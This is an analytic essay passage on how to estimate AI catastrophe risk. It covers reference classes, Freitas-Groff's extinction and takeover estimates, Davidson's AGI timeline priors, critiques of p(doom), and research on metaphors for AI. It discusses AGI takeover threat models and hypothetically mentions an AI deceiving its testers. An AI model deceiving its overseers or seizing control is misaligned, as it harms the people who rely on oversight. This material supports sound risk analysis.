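### Fears that people remember as foolish

People often use the history of panics to dismiss present worries. For example, the Washington think tank ITIF introduces *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020) by describing "generations of fear mongers" who blamed society's ills on books, bicycles, video games and email.

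This list contains only fears that now look foolish. It leaves out leaded petrol, which several American scientists warned about in the 1920s. Manufacturers sold it anyway, and it poisoned people for decades before the United States banned it for cars in 1996. Nobody calls those warnings a panic, because they were right. Suppose people had raised alarms about 100 technologies. Someone who collected only the false alarms would have a list with no justified ones, whether 30 or 90 of the 100 had been justified.

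A fear can also look foolish in hindsight because people acted on it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones, in which concern faded as societies adapted. It suggests some current worries about AI may also fade. But societies adapted to cameras partly by making laws. In 1890, the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis cited instant photography when they argued for a legal right to privacy, and American courts and legislatures later created one.

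Fears may fade without anyone learning whether they were justified. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe it corrupts the young. Familiarity could have this effect whether or not the technology is harmful. Orben similarly argues that the panics she discusses ended because people moved on to worrying about something newer, not because of evidence.

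Orben does not use her cycle to predict that new technologies will be safe. She writes that the future is often too different from the past for us to predict a new technology's effects, and that someone will eventually invent a harmful one. She also wants governments to act before the evidence is complete, because a technology becomes much harder to change once everyone depends on it.

Past media panics are most relevant to similar fears, such as the fear that chatbots will ruin children's concentration. They provide very little evidence about whether people could lose control of capable AI systems. Preston was wrong about radio's effects on children's nerves, sleep and eating habits, but those mistakes would be no more informative about an AI system that deceives its testers than about a new virus.

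### Disappointment with GPT-5

People can also mistake a change in mood for evidence about AI's effects. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people who had expected a great leap were disappointed. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" then surged, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they called disappointment a bad reason to agree with them. They questioned how good someone's evidence could have been if one product update could change that person's view of AI's whole future. They added that a breakthrough the next day would be an equally bad reason to become more sceptical of their view.

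Narayanan and Kapoor also thought people had misread the release of GPT-5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in some statements that it was meant to make the product easier to use, but constant hype obscured this. GPT-5 chose automatically between a quick answer and a slower, more carefully reasoned answer, and far more people began to use the slower kind. Narayanan and Kapoor considered it a success by that standard, and the disappointment came mostly from the gap between the product and its publicity.

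Investment and progress both continued after GPT-5. Gartner (2026) reported in October that investment in AI remained strong, and that concerns about generative AI had shifted from what models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth the money. By then the best models could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so anyone who had concluded from GPT-5 that AI had reached its limits was proved wrong within about a year.

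People who expected businesses to struggle with AI had better grounds. Gartner found that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, although more than 60% expected to do so within two years. It also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

### Prices, expectations or effects

Before accepting that AI is "hype" or that fear of it is "a panic", it helps to ask what the claim is about:

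- *Prices*. "AI is a bubble" means that investors have paid too much. Future profits will test this, and the railways show that it can be true of a technology that changes everything.
- *Expectations*. "AI is in the trough" and "people are panicking about AI" describe what people believe. Surveys and press coverage can test them, but can't show whether the beliefs are right.
- *Effects*. "AI has changed little so far" is about what happens when people use it. A Gartner survey bears on this claim: only 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach.

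Someone who argues that AI can't be dangerous because it is a bubble is using prices to draw a conclusion about effects, and needs separate evidence about what the systems can do. Even the survey wouldn't provide that evidence, because a model that most companies have not yet learned to use may still be capable of serious harm.

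## Turning reference classes into a probability

To weigh an AI catastrophe against the cost of preventing it, a government needs an estimate of how likely it is. People who work on AI risk call this probability *p(doom)*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating it, and that estimates rest mostly on theoretical arguments and personal judgement.

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) is the fullest attempt to derive the probability from past cases. It won a second prize in the AI Worldviews Contest held by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Freitas-Groff calls it a rough, non-academic exercise and offers the results as a starting point that people should adjust.

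He collected many estimates of how often something like extinction followed in comparable cases and sorted them into classes. The table shows the chance of extinction that each class implies for the first fifty years with an AGI more capable than people.

| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest to highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, far more capable species | Share of other species it wipes out | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
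| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance that the threat ends humanity | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that the invention ends humanity | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
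| All classes, weighted | | | 3.75% | 0.032% |

(The geometric mean for AI systems so far must be a mistake, since it exceeds the highest estimate.) Freitas-Groff puts the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

The two overall means differ more than a hundredfold because they treat small numbers differently. Take three estimates of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%. Their arithmetic mean is about 19%, nearly all of it from the first. For the geometric mean, he converts the estimates to odds, which are 1 to 1, 1 to 15 and 1 to 899, and multiplies them. With three equally weighted estimates, the last step is to take the cube root:

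(1 × 1/15 × 1/899)^(1/3) = about 1/24

Odds of 1 to 24 equal a probability of 4%. A very small estimate greatly lowers the geometric mean of the odds but hardly affects the arithmetic mean.

If one of the classes is the right guide to AI but we don't know which, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is better, with each class weighted by the probability that it is the right one. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining several people's estimates of the same quantity.

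### Which species, and how fast

The three estimates in that example come from the same event. About half of the world's megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived. Someone who thinks AGI would affect humans as humans affected mammoths can use 50%. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Across all eight, the arrival of a great ape species eliminated an average of 6.25% of megafauna species. Across about 450 primate species, the average is 0.11%.

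Choosing between 50% and 0.11% means deciding whether AGI resembles primates in general or humans, the one primate that took over most of the land. Extinction records can't settle this, because it depends on why humans became so powerful and gorillas did not. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence may therefore bring little power until it reaches some level that only humans have reached so far.

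The class also includes mammals that people brought to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by roughly 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters had no effect.

A reader of the paper suggested a closer match. When *Homo sapiens* appeared, other human species competed with it for much the same food and land, as people might compete with AI for resources. Of roughly 18 such species, perhaps only the Neanderthals died out because of modern humans, and even that is uncertain. One in 18 is about 6%, close to the average for the whole class.

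The forecast also has to account for timing, because it covers only fifty years and the megafauna extinctions took tens of thousands. Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to the assumption that AGI would act as slowly as a biological species, which implies almost no extinctions in fifty years. He gave the other half to the assumption that the pace depends on how much computation a mind performs, in which case fifty years would be enough for AGI to do everything humans did. For estimates based on humans, the fifty-year rate is therefore about half the eventual rate.

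### Threats, defects and takeover

The class of known threats gives a far lower probability. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 150 million years, and one estimate puts the chance of bioterrorists killing everybody at about 1 in 90,000 per year. Freitas-Groff thinks this class is informative because people argue that AGI could cause extinction too, and because killing every human is very hard by any means.

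He also thinks its rates are probably too low for AGI. An asteroid strike would probably leave survivors somewhere, but an AGI trying to kill people could keep looking for them. On the other hand, the class contains only threats whose danger someone could estimate from evidence, and the danger from AGI may be less real than theirs.

For consumer products, the probability depends heavily on which outcome one counts. More than half of car models have a recall within fifty years, but the chance that a defect in a given car component kills the owner is about 3 in a billion. Neither figure is a natural estimate of the chance that a fault in AGI causes extinction, and he considers consumer products one of the least informative reference classes.

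He also estimated what share of the resources now available to humans AGI would control, using humans' share of the world's land, the assets of governments and companies, and similar figures. The result was between 5% and 60%, with a mean of 16% to 26%. He expected the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes people permanently losing control of their future, to fall between this share and the risk of extinction. But most of these figures are shares of resources, not probabilities. The fact that humans use half of the world's land doesn't mean every other species had a 50% chance of losing everything. AGI could also control a large share of resources while doing what people want with them.

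### Deriving a rate from inventions that did no harm

Threatening inventions are the hardest class to turn into a rate because none has ever caused human extinction. Dividing zero extinctions by the number of inventions gives a rate of zero, but the next invention could still cause extinction.

Freitas-Groff used a standard way around this. He started with a *prior*, a description of how plausible each possible extinction rate seems before one looks at the record, and then updated it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain the usual family of priors for such cases, called beta distributions. Choosing the prior Beta(*a*, *b*) is equivalent to having already seen *a* disasters in *a* + *b* trials. If *r* disasters then occur in *n* real trials, the new estimate of the rate is

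(*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

He chose Beta(0.5, 0.5), known as the Jeffreys prior. With no extinctions, *r* is 0, and the estimate becomes

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

For 81 harmless inventions, this is 0.5/82, or 0.61%. The 0.5 is half of a hypothetical extinction added by the prior, and the real inventions affect only the denominator.

The count of inventions is uncertain as well. He got the 81 by going through a list of historic inventions and picking out every one for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction. When he grouped them into 9 distinct categories, the estimate rose to 5.0%. He also worked out what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly accuse of threatening extinction and applied that share to the past, which gave 6.3%, equivalent to about 7 inventions. The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, although both describe the same history.

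Other priors widen the range further. The *uniform prior*, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible and gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2). For 81 inventions, this is nearly twice what the Jeffreys prior gives. Someone who believed, but very loosely, that a threatening invention had about a 1% chance of ending humanity might use Beta(0.01, 0.99).

A forecaster may also reasonably think that the true rate could be exactly zero. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) traces this idea back more than a century to Harold Jeffreys. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance that such inventions never cause extinction and spreads the other 50% evenly over all possible rates. After *n* harmless inventions, the chance that the rate is above zero has fallen to 1/(*n* + 2), and if it is above zero, its expected value is also 1/(*n* +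 2). The estimate is the product of the two, 1/(*n* + 2)².

| Prior | 81 harmless inventions | 9 harmless categories |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Jeffreys | 0.61% | 5.0% |
| 50% on a rate of exactly zero, the rest uniform | 0.015% | 0.83% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.012% | 0.10% |

The highest number in the table is about 750 times the lowest, even though everyone who calculated the numbers would agree about what happened in the past.

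This sensitivity is well known in medicine. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients, and the first 167 patients who received the new one had none. With a uniform prior, the estimated risk for the next patient is about 0.6%, four times the old agent's rate. With a prior based on the old agent's record, it is 0.022%. They conclude that supposedly neutral priors aren't neutral when an event has never happened. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are symmetric, so both put half of their probability on rates above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about a contrast agent.

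Hardly anyone would believe it about past inventions either. Freitas-Groff therefore treats his result as something like an upper bound, partly because it ignores the hundreds of thousands of years humans have survived. Someone who thinks AI is much more dangerous than gunpowder or dynamite could still reject the bound, because the formula assumes all the inventions share one rate.

He also calculated how high the rate could be before a harmless record became very surprising. If each of 81 inventions had a 5.5% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving them all. With 9 categories instead, the same calculation gives a limit of 40% per category. These are upper limits, not estimates, and using a limit as an estimate "to be safe" can backfire. Winkler and colleagues describe a case involving a test for rare metabolic disorders. The test had correctly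 cleared about 13,000 newborns when it came back positive for Casey, the daughter of one of them. Using a cautious upper limit on the rate of false alarms made the disorder look less likely, implying a 1.8% chance that she had it, while the best estimate implied 5.3%.

### Weighting the classes

Someone who can't decide which class AI belongs to can give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%. The overall probability of extinction is then

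*P* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

where *w*₁ is the weight on the first class and *r*₁ its rate. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to new species, less to known threats, and much less to the rest. To see what the weights do, it helps to keep only his two favourite classes, with their arithmetic means. A forecaster who puts a weight of 1.7% on new species and 98.3% on known threats gets

0.017 × 6.69% + 0.983 × 0.00539% = 0.12%

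Nearly all of this estimate comes from the new-species class, which the forecaster considers very unlikely to be the right comparison for AI. Doubling the weight on that class would nearly double the estimate, while doubling the rate for known threats would add only about 0.005 percentage points.

The probabilities of 0.12% and 20% are typical of a sceptical and a worried group of forecasters, respectively. No weighting of these two classes reaches 20%, since a weighted average can't exceed its largest value, which is 6.69% here. A forecaster could reach 20% by replacing the 6.69% with 50%, the share of megafauna species that died out after humans arrived, and giving it a weight of 40%. But this requires inside-view arguments, based on AI itself, that AGI would resemble humans rather than the other great apes or invasive mammals, and that it would act quickly.

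Weights can change as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds between two classes by how much likelier the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose researchers observe something that is ten times likelier if new species are the right comparison:

1. The odds of new species against known threats start at 1.7 to 98.3.
2. Multiplying by ten makes them 17 to 98.3.
3. The new weight on new species is 17 / (17 + 98.3) = 14.7%.
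4. The probability of extinction becomes 0.147 × 6.69% + 0.853 × 0.00539%, or about 1%.

A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to about 4.2%. No amount of evidence can raise it above 6.69% unless that evidence also changes the forecaster's estimate of the rate for new species.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much more likely any observation is under one class than under the other, and it isn't clear how anyone could. For example, an AI system deceiving its testers seems more likely if AI is like a new species than if it is like known threats such as asteroids. But asteroids don't have testers, so their record can't be used to estimate the probability of deception. The forecaster has to imagine what AI systems would be like if known threats were the right class, and two forecasters who imagine this differently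 will update by different amounts.

The calculation can still help people see where they disagree. In response to the complaint about reference class tennis, Freitas-Groff says that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class someone must rely on to get a high or low estimate. According to his results, people who rely more on what humans did to other animals should be more worried about AI.

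### Davidson's forecast of human-level AI

Researchers have also used reference classes to forecast when AGI will arrive. The best-known example, now mostly of historical interest, is *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021). Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year, this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, but learns nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a certain year.

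Davidson began with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It amounts to using a uniform prior. Each year counts as a *trial* that might produce AGI. After 64 failures, from 1956 to the start of 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

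which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule has absurd consequences. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. If each trial lasted a month instead of a year, the second figure would be 99%.

The main fault is the starting assumption that the first year has a 50% chance of success. Davidson replaced it with a *first-trial probability* of 1/*N*, which he chose using reference classes. He also chose a number of *virtual successes*, *v*, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting assumption. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

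1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) shows how *v*, the number of virtual successes, affects how much failures lower the estimate. If the chance starts at 1/100, 100 failures reduce it to 1/200 when *v* = 1, but only to 1/110 when *v* = 10.

The formula for harmless inventions is a special case, with *N* = 2 and *v* = 0.5. Both exercises try to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and in both the answer depends heavily on the first guess. The difference is that Davidson based his first guess on evidence from four classes:

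| Reference class | First-trial probability, per year | How informative he thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
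| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, he listed 11 achievements that had taken a median of 75 years, then allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. His cautious estimate was a 25% chance of success within 100 years, or about 1/300 per year. He used the second class to check the method. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and each gets a high probability, the method will predict more revolutions per decade than anyone should expect. For the third, he assumed that two past developments had transformed society as much as AGI would.

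The conjectures had the best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. John Venn described this trade-off between having many cases and having cases that resemble the one in question.

Davidson settled on a first-trial probability of 1/300, with one virtual success. The 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. A first-trial probability of 1/1,000 would make that chance 1.5%, and 1/100 would make it 8.9%. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was weak evidence that it was still far away. To give a very low probability for 2036, someone would have to think that, in 1956, it was reasonable to expect AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

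He then repeated the calculation with trials defined by effort, such as a percentage increase in the total work researchers had done or in the computation used for the largest AI system. These trials gave higher probabilities because both quantities were growing quickly. He combined the versions by assigning them weights, including 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built, and used Bayes' rule to update the weights on the fact that AGI had not arrived. His central estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

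These figures are unsuitable as a forecast today because they leave out what people have learned about what AI systems can do, a weakness Davidson listed even in 2021. He also assumed that spending on computation would reach only $1 billion by 2036 and then stop growing. Most current expert forecasts put AGI much earlier. The method was reasonable for someone who knew almost nothing about AI's progress, but it became less useful as evidence of that progress accumulated.

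Even a good forecast of AGI's arrival would be only one part of an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides p(doom) into four component probabilities and reports that, as far as could be established, nobody had yet asked experts to estimate them.

### The objection that there is no reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

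The first method is to count past cases. This works very well for coin tosses, well enough for car insurance, and less well for political events such as a country leaving the euro, for which the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested classes such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor think it works far less well still for extinction by AI. They note that people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as classes, and say that we can't infer from any of them whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

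The second method is to calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They can work out how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

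What remains is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster might ask people to trust the number because of a good record on other questions. They reply that a record reveals almost nothing about very small probabilities. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a number below 1%. The standard ways of scoring forecasts hardly punish this. With one common rule, the logarithmic score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure that the better forecaster came out ahead:

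1. Only about 1% of events have a true probability below 1%, so the two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions.
2. On those questions, the average difference in score is also of the order of 1%, so over all questions it is about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
3. Luck makes scores vary far more than that. To average it out, the number of forecasts must be of the order of 1/0.0001², or 100 million.

This overstates the difficulty, because it has the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly common events. Rare events allow a simpler test. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the forecaster has probably been guessing too high. But nobody can test whether skill at predicting other rare events carries over to extinction by AI. Narayanan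 and Kapoor also make this point, and it is the more serious one, because it applies the reference class problem to forecasters instead of events.

One could reply that probabilities don't need a reference class. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends assigning them to events that don't repeat, including the destruction of humanity by AI. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people construct probabilities with models instead of discovering them in the world. On this view, models can give different probabilities without any of them being wrong about a true frequency. But a government would still need to know which model to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that such probabilities are legitimate in principle. They object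 that the estimates of AI risk lack justification, and that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom.

A reader of their essay raised a further difficulty. The chance that an asteroid will destroy humanity if nobody intervenes is well defined, so we can ask how much a defence system would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. A p(doom) of 5% could mean 5% with today's precautions, with better ones or with none. A government needs to know which is meant before it can tell how much a new law would help.

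Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus answers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities are still useful for policy. Hickman argues that numerical forecasts let people check who has been right about AI's progress, and that they complement other tools such as planning for several scenarios. This is a good defence of forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. It is a weaker defence of forecasting extinction, because nobody will be able to check those forecasts.

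The best reply is that governments can't avoid the question by declining to estimate. Whatever they do about AI will be sensible at some probabilities and foolish at others, and it is often possible to work out where the line falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety measure would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that its cost is as bad as losing 10,000 lives. With 8 billion people alive, it is worth adopting if

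0.1 × *P* × 8 billion > 10,000

which means a *P* above about 1 in 80,000. The lowest figure in Freitas-Groff's overall range, 1 in 10,000, clears this easily. Now suppose that a much more drastic measure would reduce the risk by the same amount, but at a cost as bad as losing 10 million lives. It is worth adopting only if *P* is above 1.25%, which lies well inside his range, so the decision depends on which class one trusts.

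The objection is therefore much stronger against drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, than against modest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader added that governments should also check that their policies would be good enough if the risk turned out to be high.

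## How the public and experts choose comparisons for AI

People usually compare AI with something it reminds them of, and few list the possible comparisons and weigh each one. Psychologists have studied how people draw comparisons like these since the 1980s, but their best-known experiments concern stories, war and crime. The research on AI is newer and consists largely of surveys, which can show what people compare AI with but not whether the comparison changed their minds.

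### What makes an analogy good and what brings it to mind

In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed the *structure-mapping theory* of analogy. She argued that a good analogy carries over the relations between things and leaves most of their individual features behind. One of her examples was the comparison of an atom with the solar system:

1. Match the objects. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons.
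2. Drop the features of single objects, such as the sun's yellow colour. Nobody infers that a nucleus is yellow.
3. Keep the relations. The sun attracts the planets, so the nucleus attracts the electrons.
4. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The sun's attraction and its greater mass together cause the planets to revolve around it, so people carry over that whole group. The sun is also hotter than the planets, but this plays no part in why they revolve, so people drop it.

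The theory helps to state what a comparison for AI commits someone to. In the comparison with print, the press corresponds to the AI model and printers to AI companies. The important causal chain is that copying became cheap, more text circulated than the authorities could check, and the authorities lost influence. In the comparison with a new species, AI takes the place of humans, and humans take the place of other animals. The causal chain is that humans planned better than other animals and gained control of the land, and other species then declined. Presses and chatbots both produce text, and chatbots and humans both talk, but neither similarity matters unless it is part of the chain. Even a close match doesn't prove that AI will have the same effects, because one of the causes may be missing.

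People recognise good comparisons more easily than they think of them. In experiments that Gentner published with Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus in 1993, participants read short stories. About a week later, they read new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. In one original, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter who has shot at her with a badly made arrow, and he promises to leave hawks alone. One new story had the same plot, but with warring countries, missiles and computers. Another had a bird, a hunter and feathers, but a different plot. Stories with similar characters reminded people of the originals much more often than stories with similar plots did. Yet when people judged which pairs of stories supported sound conclusions, they favoured pairs with similar plots.

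If the same is true of AI, the first comparison that comes to mind may be based on a superficial similarity. A chatbot may remind people of a person because it uses "I" and answers in full sentences, or of a search engine because users type questions into a box on a screen. We can't infer much from either feature about what will happen if AI systems become more capable than people.

Irrelevant details can also influence decisions. In 1981, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students in a political science course a description of an imaginary crisis, in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. Every student faced the same strategic problem, but Gilovich varied the incidental details. In one version, which contained reminders of the Second World War, officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees fled in boxcars.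 In the other, the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War, and the refugees fled in small boats.

Students who read the first version recommended more forceful intervention. Many people learned from Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler's demands in 1938, to resist aggressors early, and from Vietnam to stay out of other countries' wars. The name of a hall is no reason to prefer either lesson. This was a classroom exercise about a fictional crisis, so it doesn't show how much such details affect real officials.

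Even people who agree on a comparison can disagree about which parts correspond. In January 1991, at the start of the American-led war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Barbara Spellman and Keith Holyoak asked students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to say who or what corresponded to President George Bush, the United States and the other parties. They reported in 1992 that some students matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and others with Winston Churchill. Those who chose Roosevelt tended to match the United States of 1991 with the United States of the 1940s, while those who chose Churchill tended to match it with Britain. In a further experiment, Spellman and Holyoak influenced these choices by having students read different but historically accurate summaries of the Second World War.

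The students' answers were mostly consistent within each version of the analogy, but the analogy didn't determine which version to use. Similarly, two people could accept the comparison of AI with a new species and still expect opposite outcomes. If AI systems correspond to early humans, people could correspond to mammoths, which died out, or to dogs, which multiplied under human care.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

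Maas and others who argue that metaphors for AI influence policy often cite a set of experiments about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus infecting a city or a real wild beast preying on one. Participants suggested finding the source of the virus and preventing its spread, or hunting down the beast and then killing or caging it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky wanted to know whether people would apply the same reasoning to crime.

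In the main experiments, participants read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. All participants within each experiment saw the same crime figures.

| Participants | How the researchers introduced "beast" or "virus" | What participants did | Did the word make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 485 | Matching language throughout, such as "preying" or "infecting" | Proposed a solution | Yes |
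| 347 | One word in the first sentence | Proposed a solution | Yes |
| 312 | Participants gave a synonym for the word, then read a report without it | Proposed a solution | No |
| 185 | One word in the first sentence | Chose an issue to investigate | Yes |
| 190 | One word in the last sentence | Chose an issue to investigate | No |

When the metaphor affected people's solutions, about seven in ten of those who read about crime as a beast wanted tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who read about it as a virus. This gap was larger than the one between Republicans and Democrats. When asked what had influenced them most, participants cited the crime statistics rather than the metaphor.

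Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people understand what they read next, which would explain why it had no effect when it came in the last sentence. But this explanation depends on comparing two fairly small experiments, one with a detectable effect and one without. The real effects could have been much closer than they appeared.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran further studies, reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), in which people chose from a list of policies. The metaphor still affected their choices, but very few participants thought it had played an important part.

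Other researchers then failed to find the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version of the report, in which crime was simply a "problem". They also wrote versions that left out other phrases in the original report that suited both metaphors, such as "defense systems have weakened". In two experiments, they asked people for their policy preferences both before and after reading.

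None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting phrases. Reading about crime increased support for enforcement whether the report called crime a beast, a virus or a problem.

The first three experiments had at least a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. Steen and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, and they recruited enough people for the fourth experiment. Their results are therefore hard to reconcile with a large, general effect, though a small one could still have gone undetected.

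The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, responded with new data in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They reported that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, but that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning in two new experiments. They argued that researchers need up-to-date information about what people think of each policy. This is reasonable, since the effect depends on which policies count as enforcement. The 2013 experiments, for example, counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement, but other people might regard them as community work. An effect that depends on such details is a weak basis for predicting how a metaphor will influence people in a different debate.

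In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) makes this kind of prediction. Stone cites the 2013 experiments, among others, as evidence that metaphors can overcome fixed biases, and argues that opinion on AI policy is especially vulnerable because the subject is complex and unfamiliar. For instance, calling AI development a "race" draws attention to speed and away from safety. Stone may be right, since people with few settled views on AI could be easier to influence than people who have thought about crime for years. But none of the experiments Stone cites for this point shows that it holds for AI, and even the results on crime are disputed.

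### What Americans compare AI with

The largest study of the public's comparisons for AI is *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 in each of twelve months, with samples that matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like … because …" in their own words. After the researchers discarded unusable answers, including 276 that seemed to be written by a chatbot, 11,790 metaphors remained.

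Software sorted most of these by meaning into 50 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 categories. The table gives the most common categories and some rarer ones.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
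| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Mirror | 4% | Fell |
| Child | 4% | Rose |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| Animal | 2% | No clear change |
| Lifeform, such as a plant or an ecosystem | 2% | No clear change |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

The comparisons that dominate arguments about AI risk are rare here. Neither the printing press nor electricity has a category of its own. About 17% of people compared AI with a medium, if we count search engines, libraries (5%) and mirrors as media. Animals and lifeforms together account for less than 4%.

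Judging by the published examples, even those 4% mostly didn't have the new-species argument in mind. One person compared AI to a dog trained to do tricks, and another to a tame wolf that could become dangerous. In these answers, AI is the animal and humans are its trainers, while people who fear a new species reverse these roles. Spellman and Holyoak's students similarly disagreed about the roles.

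The question also limits what we can learn about risk from the answers. Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, not for what it will do to the world. Someone might call a chatbot a calculator because it turns inputs into outputs and still be very worried about AI's future.

To measure attitudes that people might not state directly, the researchers used a language model to estimate whether each metaphor treated AI as human. They also scored each metaphor's warmth and competence by comparing its wording with lists of words that people associate with those traits or their opposites. Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. The period began about six months after ChatGPT's release, and companies released several major new models before it ended, but the survey can't show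 whether these releases caused the changes.

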